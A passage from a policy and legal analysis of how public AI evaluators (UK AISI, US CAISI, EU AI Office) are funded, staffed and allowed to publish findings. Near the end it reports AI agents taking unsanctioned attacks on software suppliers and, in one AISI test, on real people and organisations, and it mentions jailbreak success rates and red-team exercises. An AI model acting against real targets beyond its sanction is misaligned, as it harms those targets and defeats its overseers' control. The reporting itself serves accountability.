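The AI Office has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists running evaluations among them. The office started by sending formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Some requests asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

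If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had. The power may already have some effect, because companies know that even an informal request from the AI Office could lead to an evaluation. The UK institute can't count on that effect when it makes requests.

The European power has gaps, too. The act's duties mainly concern models that a company has placed on the EU market, so the AI Office has a much weaker claim to a model still in the laboratory. A company can avoid the power by not offering a model in Europe. A hostile company could also meet its legal duty by opening an interface and answering questions slowly, while the British testers can ask an engineer when relations are good. The AI Office also seems interested in closer contact, since the European Commission, in its *Call for participants*, asks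 experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models.

American export controls could stop a European evaluation as easily as a British one. The EU's larger market gives it more bargaining power, which may make the US government more careful, but no American restriction has yet conflicted with a demand under Article 92.

### What happens when the auditor's client pays

Taxpayers fund the UK institute and the US center, which protects both from the most direct kind of financial dependence on developers. Private evaluators often lack this protection. METR, a nonprofit that tests models before release, receives computing credits from the companies it works with, according to Hatheway. A field experiment in India measured how such dependence can affect auditors' honesty.

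The state of Gujarat has long required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Ordinarily, the factory chose and paid the auditor, and could hire a different one the next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that assigned about half of 473 plants at random to a different system and left the rest under the old one.

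Under the new system, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Soon after the auditors' visits, independent engineers did back-checks by measuring the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

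Under the old system, the auditors' reports were unreliable, with readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

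Emissions also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary from plant to plant). The average cut was modest, but the cuts were concentrated among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have done little if nobody had checked the readings, and back-checks might not have helped much if the factory could still dismiss a strict auditor.

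### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat results apply most directly to private evaluators that a developer selects. OpenAI chose its four outside evaluators, as the factories once chose their auditors. The evaluators may well be honest, since their reputations depend on it, but the Indian auditors' reputations presumably depended on honesty too. A public body could assign private evaluators to developers from an approved list and pay them from a common fund.

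A government evaluator depends on developers for access to models, much as a private auditor depends on clients for fees. Public funding stops a developer from controlling testers' income, but the developer can still decide whether they get to test its next model. The Gujarat factories could not refuse an audit because the law required one. Random assignment is also of little use when a country has only one public evaluator and a handful of developers, although the evaluator could rotate its staff so that no team spent years with the same company.

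Back-checks would be easier to copy. Another country's institute could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. If the evaluator had distorted five results, repeating a fifth of its tests would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one of them. Britain and America have tested models jointly before, so this is plausible, but the second institute would also need access to the model. The British institute could not have back-checked an American test of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 because it lacked that access.

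A back-check also works best when the result is a number. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, and a large difference needs explaining. Repeating an AI test would likewise expose a false score, but it wouldn't reveal that an evaluator had described an accurate score too favorably.

### Levies and direct payment

A government that wants developers to bear the cost of testing can impose a levy, a compulsory charge on every company in an industry, instead of letting each developer choose and pay its own tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, already covers its costs this way. A developer that hires its own evaluator can take its money elsewhere if it dislikes the report, but it would still owe a levy.

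A levy can still give a large company leverage if that company pays too much of the total. Before it failed in 2008, the American savings bank Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. AI has even fewer large companies than banking. If a levy raised the UK institute's £66 million and one developer paid 40 percent, that developer's departure from the British market would cost the institute £26.4 million a year. The law could prevent this by fixing the total and dividing any shortfall among the remaining companies, or by having the Treasury cover it.

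Charging developers a fee for each test would encourage them to submit fewer models and give the evaluator a reason to please frequent customers. A levy based on sales or on the computing power a company uses for training would have neither effect. In Britain, a levy on domestic sales would be more practical, because the largest developers do most of their training abroad.

Industry can still gain influence over an evaluator funded by a levy if the levy is regularly renegotiated. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992. Congress renews the system every five years after the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry, and the agency commits to review deadlines in return for the fees. Patients benefit from faster reviews, but the companies have gained a say in how the agency works. AI developers in a similar negotiation would probably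 ask for shorter tests, which could limit an evaluator to automated tests.

A levy on developers can reduce ministers' control over the evaluator's budget only if the money goes straight to the evaluator under a formula set in law. If the Treasury collects it and ministers decide each year how much to pass on, the developers bear the cost and the evaluator's director still has to keep ministers happy. Under either arrangement, a company could pay the levy in full and still refuse to give the evaluator access to its next model.

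### Staff who come from developers and go back

Evaluators have to recruit partly from developers, since nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with attracting excellent technical staff despite its lower salaries. Some of these staff will eventually want higher pay, and the companies whose models they have tested are obvious employers.

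A tester who hopes to work for a company might avoid embarrassing it, or might try to impress it by finding a flaw that its own engineers missed. Trying to impress it this way is quite realistic, because companies want to hire people who can break their safeguards. The wish to impress is less likely to prevent leniency when the tester judges whether the company has behaved responsibly, because a harsh judgement displays no technical skill.

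Shares create a simpler conflict. Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares. A former employee who became a tester and still owned $1 million worth would lose $10,000 if a report reduced the company's value by 1 percent. A tester who owned shares in a rival could be tempted to be too harsh. Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but employees of private companies often cannot sell whenever they like. The usual alternative is recusal, which means staying out of any work on the company.

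American law already covers much of this for the US center's staff, because they are federal employees. A criminal statute bars them from official work on a matter that would affect their own financial interests, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but shares in private companies are not. Under federal ethics rules, officials should also stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The Commerce Department could have applied this rule to Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher.

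The American rules are looser about people who leave. Another criminal statute permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, but it does not stop them from taking the job. A tester could evaluate a company's model in May and join its safety team in June, as long as she stopped working on the company's models once they began negotiating the job.

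British civil servants, including those at the institute, must declare relevant interests. Under the Business Appointment Rules, many also need permission to take an outside job for one or two years after they leave, depending on their rank. Their department can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby the government. Breaking these rules is not a crime, so the British system depends more on convention than the American one.

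These rules apply across government and were not written for a small team that tests models from a handful of companies. Suppose three of an evaluator's eight biosecurity specialists used to work for the same developer. When that developer's model arrives with two weeks for testing, recusal leaves five people to do the work. A manager will be tempted to grant exceptions, and some may be sensible. The evaluator could state in each report how many of its authors had worked for the developer in the past two years and whether any had received an exception. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

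A longer cooling-off period, the time a former official must wait before joining a company, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make recruitment harder, since testers already accept lower pay and would be giving up part of their later careers too. The evaluator could pay them while they wait. If 20 testers left the UK institute to join developers each year and each received half of a £100,000 salary, this would cost £1 million a year, about 1.5 percent of the institute's present budget.

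## Who owns the findings

When a test ends, the evaluator has a draft report, the questions it asked, a record of the model's answers, and whatever the developer told it in confidence. Different rules apply to each, so an evaluator can own its report and still have no right to release it.

| What someone may own or control | Who usually holds it | What it allows the holder to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the report | The Crown in Britain; nobody in the US if federal employees wrote it | Stop others copying the text |
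| Test questions and code | The evaluator, or a contractor that wrote them | Keep them private or set conditions for their use |
| The model's answers and logs | Depends on the access agreement and on whose computers run the model | Recheck the result or prove it to a sceptic |
| Information the developer disclosed | The developer | Stop the evaluator passing it on |
| The decision to publish | Depends on the agreement and on the evaluator's superiors | Put the finding in front of the public |

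Test questions need protection because a developer that had them could train a model to refuse exactly those questions, making it look safer than it is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what a test is for and in what context its results apply. But it accepts "selective disclosure", which the AI Security Institute describes as holding back material such as chemical and biological test sets and ways of breaking safeguards.

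SecureBio, which tests how far AI models could help people misuse biology, shares some of its test questions and keeps others private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, the shared ones have probably leaked. SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores, so they can't work on individual questions.

The model's answers matter most when somebody disputes the result. An evaluator that kept only the scores can't disprove a company's claim that the testers misgraded a third of the answers. In March 2026 the US center began research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for testing AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Such software could let a developer and an evaluator each keep their secrets, but testers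 should make sure they can still take the answers with them.

### Why copyright settles little

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but anyone may use the facts themselves. Suppose a British government tester writes that a model's filter checks only the first 4,000 words of a request. The Crown owns the copyright in that sentence, as it does in anything civil servants write as part of their jobs. But if the developer disclosed the fact in confidence, the tester may not publish it in any words. A developer that has read the tester's draft can describe the results in its own words without infringing the Crown's copyright.

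Crown ownership also does little to protect the testers' independence. The UK institute is part of a ministry, so its reports legally belong to the same government whose ministers may dislike them.

American copyright law doesn't protect works that federal employees produce as part of their duties. Anyone may therefore reprint the US center's assessment of GLM-5.2, and the center can't use that law to stop a developer from training on questions its staff wrote. To prevent such training, it has to keep the questions secret or forbid the training in a contract.

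A document's lack of copyright does not give the public a right to see it. The Trump administration has kept its AI security framework private, and prominent groups from the left and right asked for it in a letter in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Confidence and information requests in Britain

In English law, a duty of confidence can arise without a contract. Since *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969), courts have asked whether the information was confidential, whether the recipient got it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and whether the recipient then used it without permission. An unreleased model's design would easily meet the first two conditions. A weakness that the testers discovered themselves is a harder case, because the developer did not tell them about it,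 but they could find it only with the access the developer gave them.

A court can allow disclosure if the public interest is strong enough. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees had given a newspaper internal documents that raised doubts about a breath-testing device used to convict drunk drivers. The manufacturer sued for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish because unreliable readings could lead to wrongful convictions. A finding that a widely used AI model helps people make weapons might also qualify, but few civil servants would want to publish it without knowing whether a court would agree.

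People outside government can ask for a finding under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The institute would have several possible grounds for refusing.

| Exemption | What it might cover | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Information provided in confidence (section 41) | Design details from the developer | Not under the act, but it matters to whether a duty of confidence exists |
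| Commercial interests (section 43) | A result that would cost the developer customers | Yes |
| Research (section 22A) | Results from a continuing study that the institute means to publish | Yes |
| Policy formulation (section 35) | A briefing that uses the finding to advise ministers | Yes |
| National security (section 24) | Details that would help an attacker | Yes |

Section 41 covers only information that a public body obtained from somebody else. The institute's own scores do not clearly qualify, although a report may mix them with the developer's secrets. To withhold the scores, officials would more likely rely on the exemption for commercial interests, and would have to explain why withholding them served the public better than releasing them. A separate exemption, with no public interest test, covers information that comes from or relates to GCHQ. Because the National Cyber Security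 Centre is part of GCHQ, findings from joint work with it could be exempt from disclosure entirely.

These exemptions generally let officials refuse a request but don't forbid them to publish. An institute could release a commercially awkward score unless a contract or a duty of confidence prevented it. The institute's founding paper gives outsiders no extra right to see its findings. The UK government promised in the paper that the institute would "appropriately" share its findings with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public, but left officials to decide what was appropriate.

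### American law and the five-year rule

American testers face a harsher penalty for saying too much. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The act also protects other confidential business information, so a tester who is unsure whether a detail is protected has a good reason to leave it out.

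The US Freedom of Information Act has a matching exception, Exemption 4, for trade secrets and for confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper sought each shop's food stamp revenue. The Supreme Court rejected an older test that made companies show substantial competitive harm, and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer's documents would easily meet that standard. Because the Trade Secrets Act covers much the same material, an agency usually can't choose to publish information that falls under Exemption 4.

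A score that federal testers produced themselves was not obtained from the company, which leaves a gap in confidentiality protection. Congress closed much of this gap for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or knowledge. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, bars the laboratory from disclosing confidential commercial information that it got from the partner, with no time limit. If the joint work produces information that would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may withhold it from the public, including from information requests, for up to five years after its creation.

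A finding from June 2026 could therefore stay confidential until June 2031, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. But the statute uses the word "may", so the director can also release the result at once. It is also debatable whether a safeguard's failure rate is commercial information of this kind. A developer could argue that it is, because customers would leave if they knew the rate. A journalist could reply that the rate concerns a danger to the public and that a public laboratory measured it.

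Classification is a separate barrier to publishing results from tests that the center runs in classified settings. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information regardless of who produced it, and a developer's consent to publication would not remove that protection.

### What the agreements reveal

It is unclear from the announcements whether the center's agreements with developers are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). In 2024, NIST called the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding. The center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it did not specify their legal form. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* uses the phrase "cooperative research",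 which resembles the statutory term but could be an ordinary description.

NIST, the center's parent agency, uses CRADAs for other AI work. The center's agreement with OpenMined is one, and NIST (2026) requires organisations that join its relaunched AI research consortium to sign one too. NIST named the form of agreement in both cases but not for the developers, which may mean that their agreements take another form. This is weak evidence, so the five-year rule could still apply to some of the center's most important findings without the public knowing.

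A memorandum of understanding is usually not a binding contract, so an evaluator usually could not enforce any promise in it that the evaluator may publish its conclusions. The evaluator would still be legally bound to protect the developer's secrets, by the Trade Secrets Act in America and the duty of confidence in Britain.

According to Hansard, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in March 2026 that the government had published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda are broad statements of cooperation. Narayan's examples of the resulting work were an assistant for government websites and help for the Ministry of Justice. The detailed terms on which the institute tests unreleased models do not appear to be public.

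Information requests have not filled the gap. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the consultancy Valliance asked about the OpenAI memorandum and was told that the technology ministry had run no trials under it in seven months. The answer concerned the use of OpenAI's products in public services, not the testing of its models.

Another requester asked for every current and former access agreement, memorandum and contract with 14 organisations, including two Anthropic companies. The UK government refused because finding them would exceed the cost limit for a central government department, which is £600, or 24 hours of work. It did not have to say whether any exemption covered the agreements.

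A request for one testing agreement with one developer would be much harder to refuse on cost. Officials would also struggle to argue that the whole agreement was information provided in confidence. In 2006 the Information Tribunal considered Derry City Council's agreement with the airline Ryanair for use of the council's airport. It held that a negotiated contract was not information that one side had obtained from the other. The government could still claim that disclosure would damage commercial interests or national security, but the requester could challenge that claim before the Information Commissioner.

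### Findings in the developers' own reports

Some government findings appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model about its abilities, risks and safeguards. Others appear on company blogs. NIST (2025) announced in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after tests by the US center and the UK institute, and sent readers to the companies' websites for the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also pointed readers to the companies' own accounts.

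Publishing findings in the company's system card has advantages. Only the company can confirm what it changed after a test, and the card may be the only outlet for a finding that the evaluator can't release. But the company chooses the wording. Suppose government testers report ten flaws and the company fixes eight before launch. Its system card could truthfully thank them for finding "several vulnerabilities" that helped it strengthen the model, without mentioning the two it didn't fix. Readers can't tell whether the testers approved that sentence or first read it on launch day unless the company discloses this in the card.

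Unpublished findings also make it hard to compare evaluators. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports that list flaws found by the UK institute list none found by the US center. The British testers may be more skilled, but the companies could also have left out American findings, or the center could have classified them.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that would make omissions easier to spot. Developers would state what their chemical and biological tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. Readers could then see when a card gives a score without the conditions behind it. A tester who disagrees with the company's summary still needs somewhere else to publish. The UK institute has used its own website for this, most notably for its post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so its agreement with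 Anthropic evidently did not prevent all unflattering publications.

One earlier American arrangement gave developers even more control. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, became an approved outside evaluator for the US institute before the institute was renamed in 2025. According to Scale, developers could have their models tested and then "choose whether to share the results" with the government. Scale argued that this would encourage voluntary testing, and it probably would. But if ten developers had their models tested and the four with poor results withheld them, officials would see only the six good results.

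### What private evaluators ask for

Private evaluators have written down conditions that a government body could copy. SecureBio and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, developed a standard called AEF-1. In applying it, SecureBio says that it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text. Developers see the report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove bad results. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details. When it cuts anything, it tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

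Under AEF-1, SecureBio also discloses which versions of the model it tested, for how long, and whether better access might have changed its judgement. It discloses any funding and accepts none that depends on the result. As an additional practice of its own, it publishes a report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend similar terms for testers who work inside a developer's offices. The developer would get a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The researchers acknowledge that developers have a reason to be wary, because a court might force someone to hand over board minutes or an incident report once a company has shared them.

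Comments from the developer can improve a report. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days on site when they investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts. The investigation took six days in all. An evaluator that showed no one its drafts would miss such corrections.

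*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer respond to the final findings by fixing the problem or giving reasons for disputing it. The evaluator would then retest, a panel of other evaluators would examine any remaining disputes, and the record would show any that were left unresolved. The developer and an oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, overall result and limitations.

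The same proposal would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so a developer could not get a clean report by withholding documents. The UK institute or the US center could adopt this rule without any developer's agreement, because it concerns only how testers describe their own work.

The conditions don't fully carry over to a government evaluator. If the developer has no veto, SecureBio can decide for itself whether to publish. If the UK institute won the same right from a developer, the right would belong to the government, and a minister could still decide not to publish.

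### Four clauses and one result

Small differences in an access agreement can determine whether the public ever sees a finding. Suppose government testers make 40 attempts to bypass an unreleased model's safeguards and get working help with a cyberattack. Fourteen attempts (35 percent) succeed, and the testers finish 21 days before launch. The table gives two versions of the clauses that would matter most.

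| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Both sides must agree on the text, with no deadline | The developer has 14 days to comment, then the evaluator settles the text |
| Redaction | The developer may remove anything it considers commercially sensitive | The developer may remove only trade secrets; the evaluator removes details that would help attackers and says whether any cut affects the conclusions |
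| Right to publish | The developer must consent in writing | The evaluator may publish its conclusions and the evidence for them |
| Survival after termination | The evaluator deletes its records; only its duty of confidentiality continues | The evaluator keeps its records and may publish findings from completed work |

Under the weak clauses, the developer can keep the public from learning almost all of the findings without breaking the agreement. It spends 18 days on the draft, then asks for two more weeks to check the grading. On day 21 it launches the model with a system card that thanks government testers for helping to improve its safeguards. In the fifth week it deletes the 35 percent figure as commercially sensitive, so the sentence says only that some attacks succeeded. It never consents to publication. Three months later it ends the agreement, and the testers delete the transcripts.

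Under the strong clauses, the developer replies on day 14. It shows that the model's attack code did not run in two of the 14 successes, and the testers agree and correct the figure to 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. The developer has also improved the safeguards, so the testers try another 40 times and succeed four times. On day 20 they publish both figures, 30 percent before the fix and 10 percent after it, but withhold the prompts that worked. Customers can read the report before the launch, and the developer gets credit for the improvement.

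One weak clause can undo the others. If the agreement had strong terms on comments, redaction and publication but a weak one on survival, the developer could end the agreement on day 13, just before the comment period ran out. The testers would then have to delete their records and would lose the right to publish. If only the redaction clause were weak, the testers could publish on time, but the developer could remove the number that made the finding informative.

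Developers can fairly object to the strong version that fourteen days may be too short to repair a serious flaw, and that a report that safeguards fail three times in ten could attract attackers even if it leaves out the prompts. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish technical details. An access agreement could allow the same delay for the method of attack and still let the evaluator release the success rate before the launch. The agreement would also have to be a binding contract, because strong clauses in a memorandum of understanding would only record what the developer intended when it signed.

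## Who decides what is published

Strong clauses in an access agreement can stop a developer from suppressing a finding, but they can't stop the evaluator's own government from doing so. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The center kept testing and published two more assessments in July. The UK institute published regularly all year, though no statute required it to.

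### What the US center had published

In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested two American models before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and published the results. After the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, all the model assessments NIST listed in its news were of Chinese systems.

In autumn 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary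 Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that November and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

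These reports covered only a few of the 40-odd evaluations the center had completed by May 2026, so most of its work was not public even before anyone ordered a halt.

NIST also withheld a study of AI vulnerabilities before Trump returned to office, and never published it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said such studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

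### The June order and the instruction to stop

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the center's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without explanation, according to Transformer. White House officials had reportedly asked for the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Trump called off the order's signing ceremony at the last minute in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

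*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify.

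Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model they were still building would qualify, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order rules out requiring a licence to release a model. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) nevertheless judged in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

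The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention the center. It also does not direct anyone to stop publishing. It allows the agencies to share the new classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention sharing them with the public.

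About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had separately told the center to halt its public assessments while the administration implemented the order. The article, carried by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans. She gave no reason for the halt in her published comments.

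Security is a plausible reason for withholding some results. A foreign intelligence service that learned which models the NSA had designated as covered could look up the center's public scores for those models and work out roughly where the secret threshold lay. This risk would justify holding back scores for hacking, but it does not explain a halt to reports on biology or propaganda.

Rivalry inside the administration may explain more. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, according to the Journal's sources. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week also left the center out of its section on AI threats.

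The 60 days ended on August 1. The White House met the deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish its contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If "implementing" the order meant designing the framework, the reported reason for the halt no longer applied by early August.

### Two assessments that came out anyway

On July 17 the center released a full 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). It judged the model's hacking abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. Six days later the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model.

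The two institutes tested Kimi K3 quickly. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. In "The Last Ones", it attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

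| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Higher; the text gives no figure |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended with full control over what the target runs | Not given in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | Not given in the text | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

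Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leading American models, but in one of ten attempts it took over the whole simulated network, which had no defenders. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test shows that the model can take over such a network but little about how often it would. More worryingly, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but the public versions keep them on.

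The White House has not explained why these two assessments appeared during a reported halt. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or relaxed the instruction once Congress complained. The British partner on the Kimi K3 report, the AI Security Institute, may also have made that report harder to stop. It had announced in July that it planned to test the model once the weights were available, so a British result was likely to come out even without the Americans.

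By then, the center's public reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the center to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish" evaluations of both. NIST left out "as appropriate" when it described the plan in its DeepSeek announcement, but that phrase allows an official to withhold any result without departing from the plan.

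A broad instruction to publish less, or a shortage of staff and time, would explain the missing results better than an attempt to hide bad news, because the earlier results had made American models look good.

The center seems to have published no new model assessment between August and late November, and no assessment published since the June order has had an American model as its main subject. The newest model assessment on a NIST news list from mid-November is the Kimi K3 assessment, which the two institutes last updated on August 12. The list omits the GLM-5.2 report, so it may omit others. On November 24, the center's own page still displayed GLM-5.2 under its news. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping because the renamed center also issued guidance on AI incidents.

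### Questions from Congress

The first known objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. On June 30 he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued on competitive grounds that public findings help American researchers improve their own tests and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work with the center.

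Budd also wrote that the order empowered the NSA director to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text is less clear, because it gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally means the decision about which models are covered. Either way, the provision concerns the classified assessments, not the center's unclassified ones.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials how the administration decides who may use advanced models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The letter was mainly about access, but the same format would suit test findings because it requires officials to separate secret information from information that is merely embarrassing.

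Ten days later, Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking the center's reports and for removing the documents about its agreements, and he set a deadline of September 1. As a member of the minority, he could not compel an answer.

That will change in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's links with industry. The chairs could subpoena the instruction itself, if anyone wrote it down, and a list of the assessments that the center finished but did not release.

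The halt in publication is a useful test of whether exposure protects a convention. Journalists reported it almost at once, a senator from the president's party objected within the month, and OpenAI lobbied for the center, but the administration had not restored regular publication by late November. Prompt exposure did not help much because the objectors could not yet impose a serious penalty.

### How the UK institute publishes

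The UK institute posted 19 items between June 8 and October 26, 2026, ranging from model evaluations to free software for testers, according to AISI. Its first technical post, in May 2024, was summarised as a test of "leading AI models". By November 2024, the institute was naming the model and its developer in the title. In spring 2026, it published separate evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

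Some of the institute's findings were unwelcome to developers. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from British testers, so the institute's access to OpenAI's next model was already in doubt.

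The institute has also published a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents it was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed this in an incident report, described changes to its security on October 1, and on October 23 examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Ministers probably did not welcome the news that a government laboratory had lost control of its experiment. But hiding the incident would have been wrong, and also risky, because people outside the institute were affected and might have revealed it themselves.

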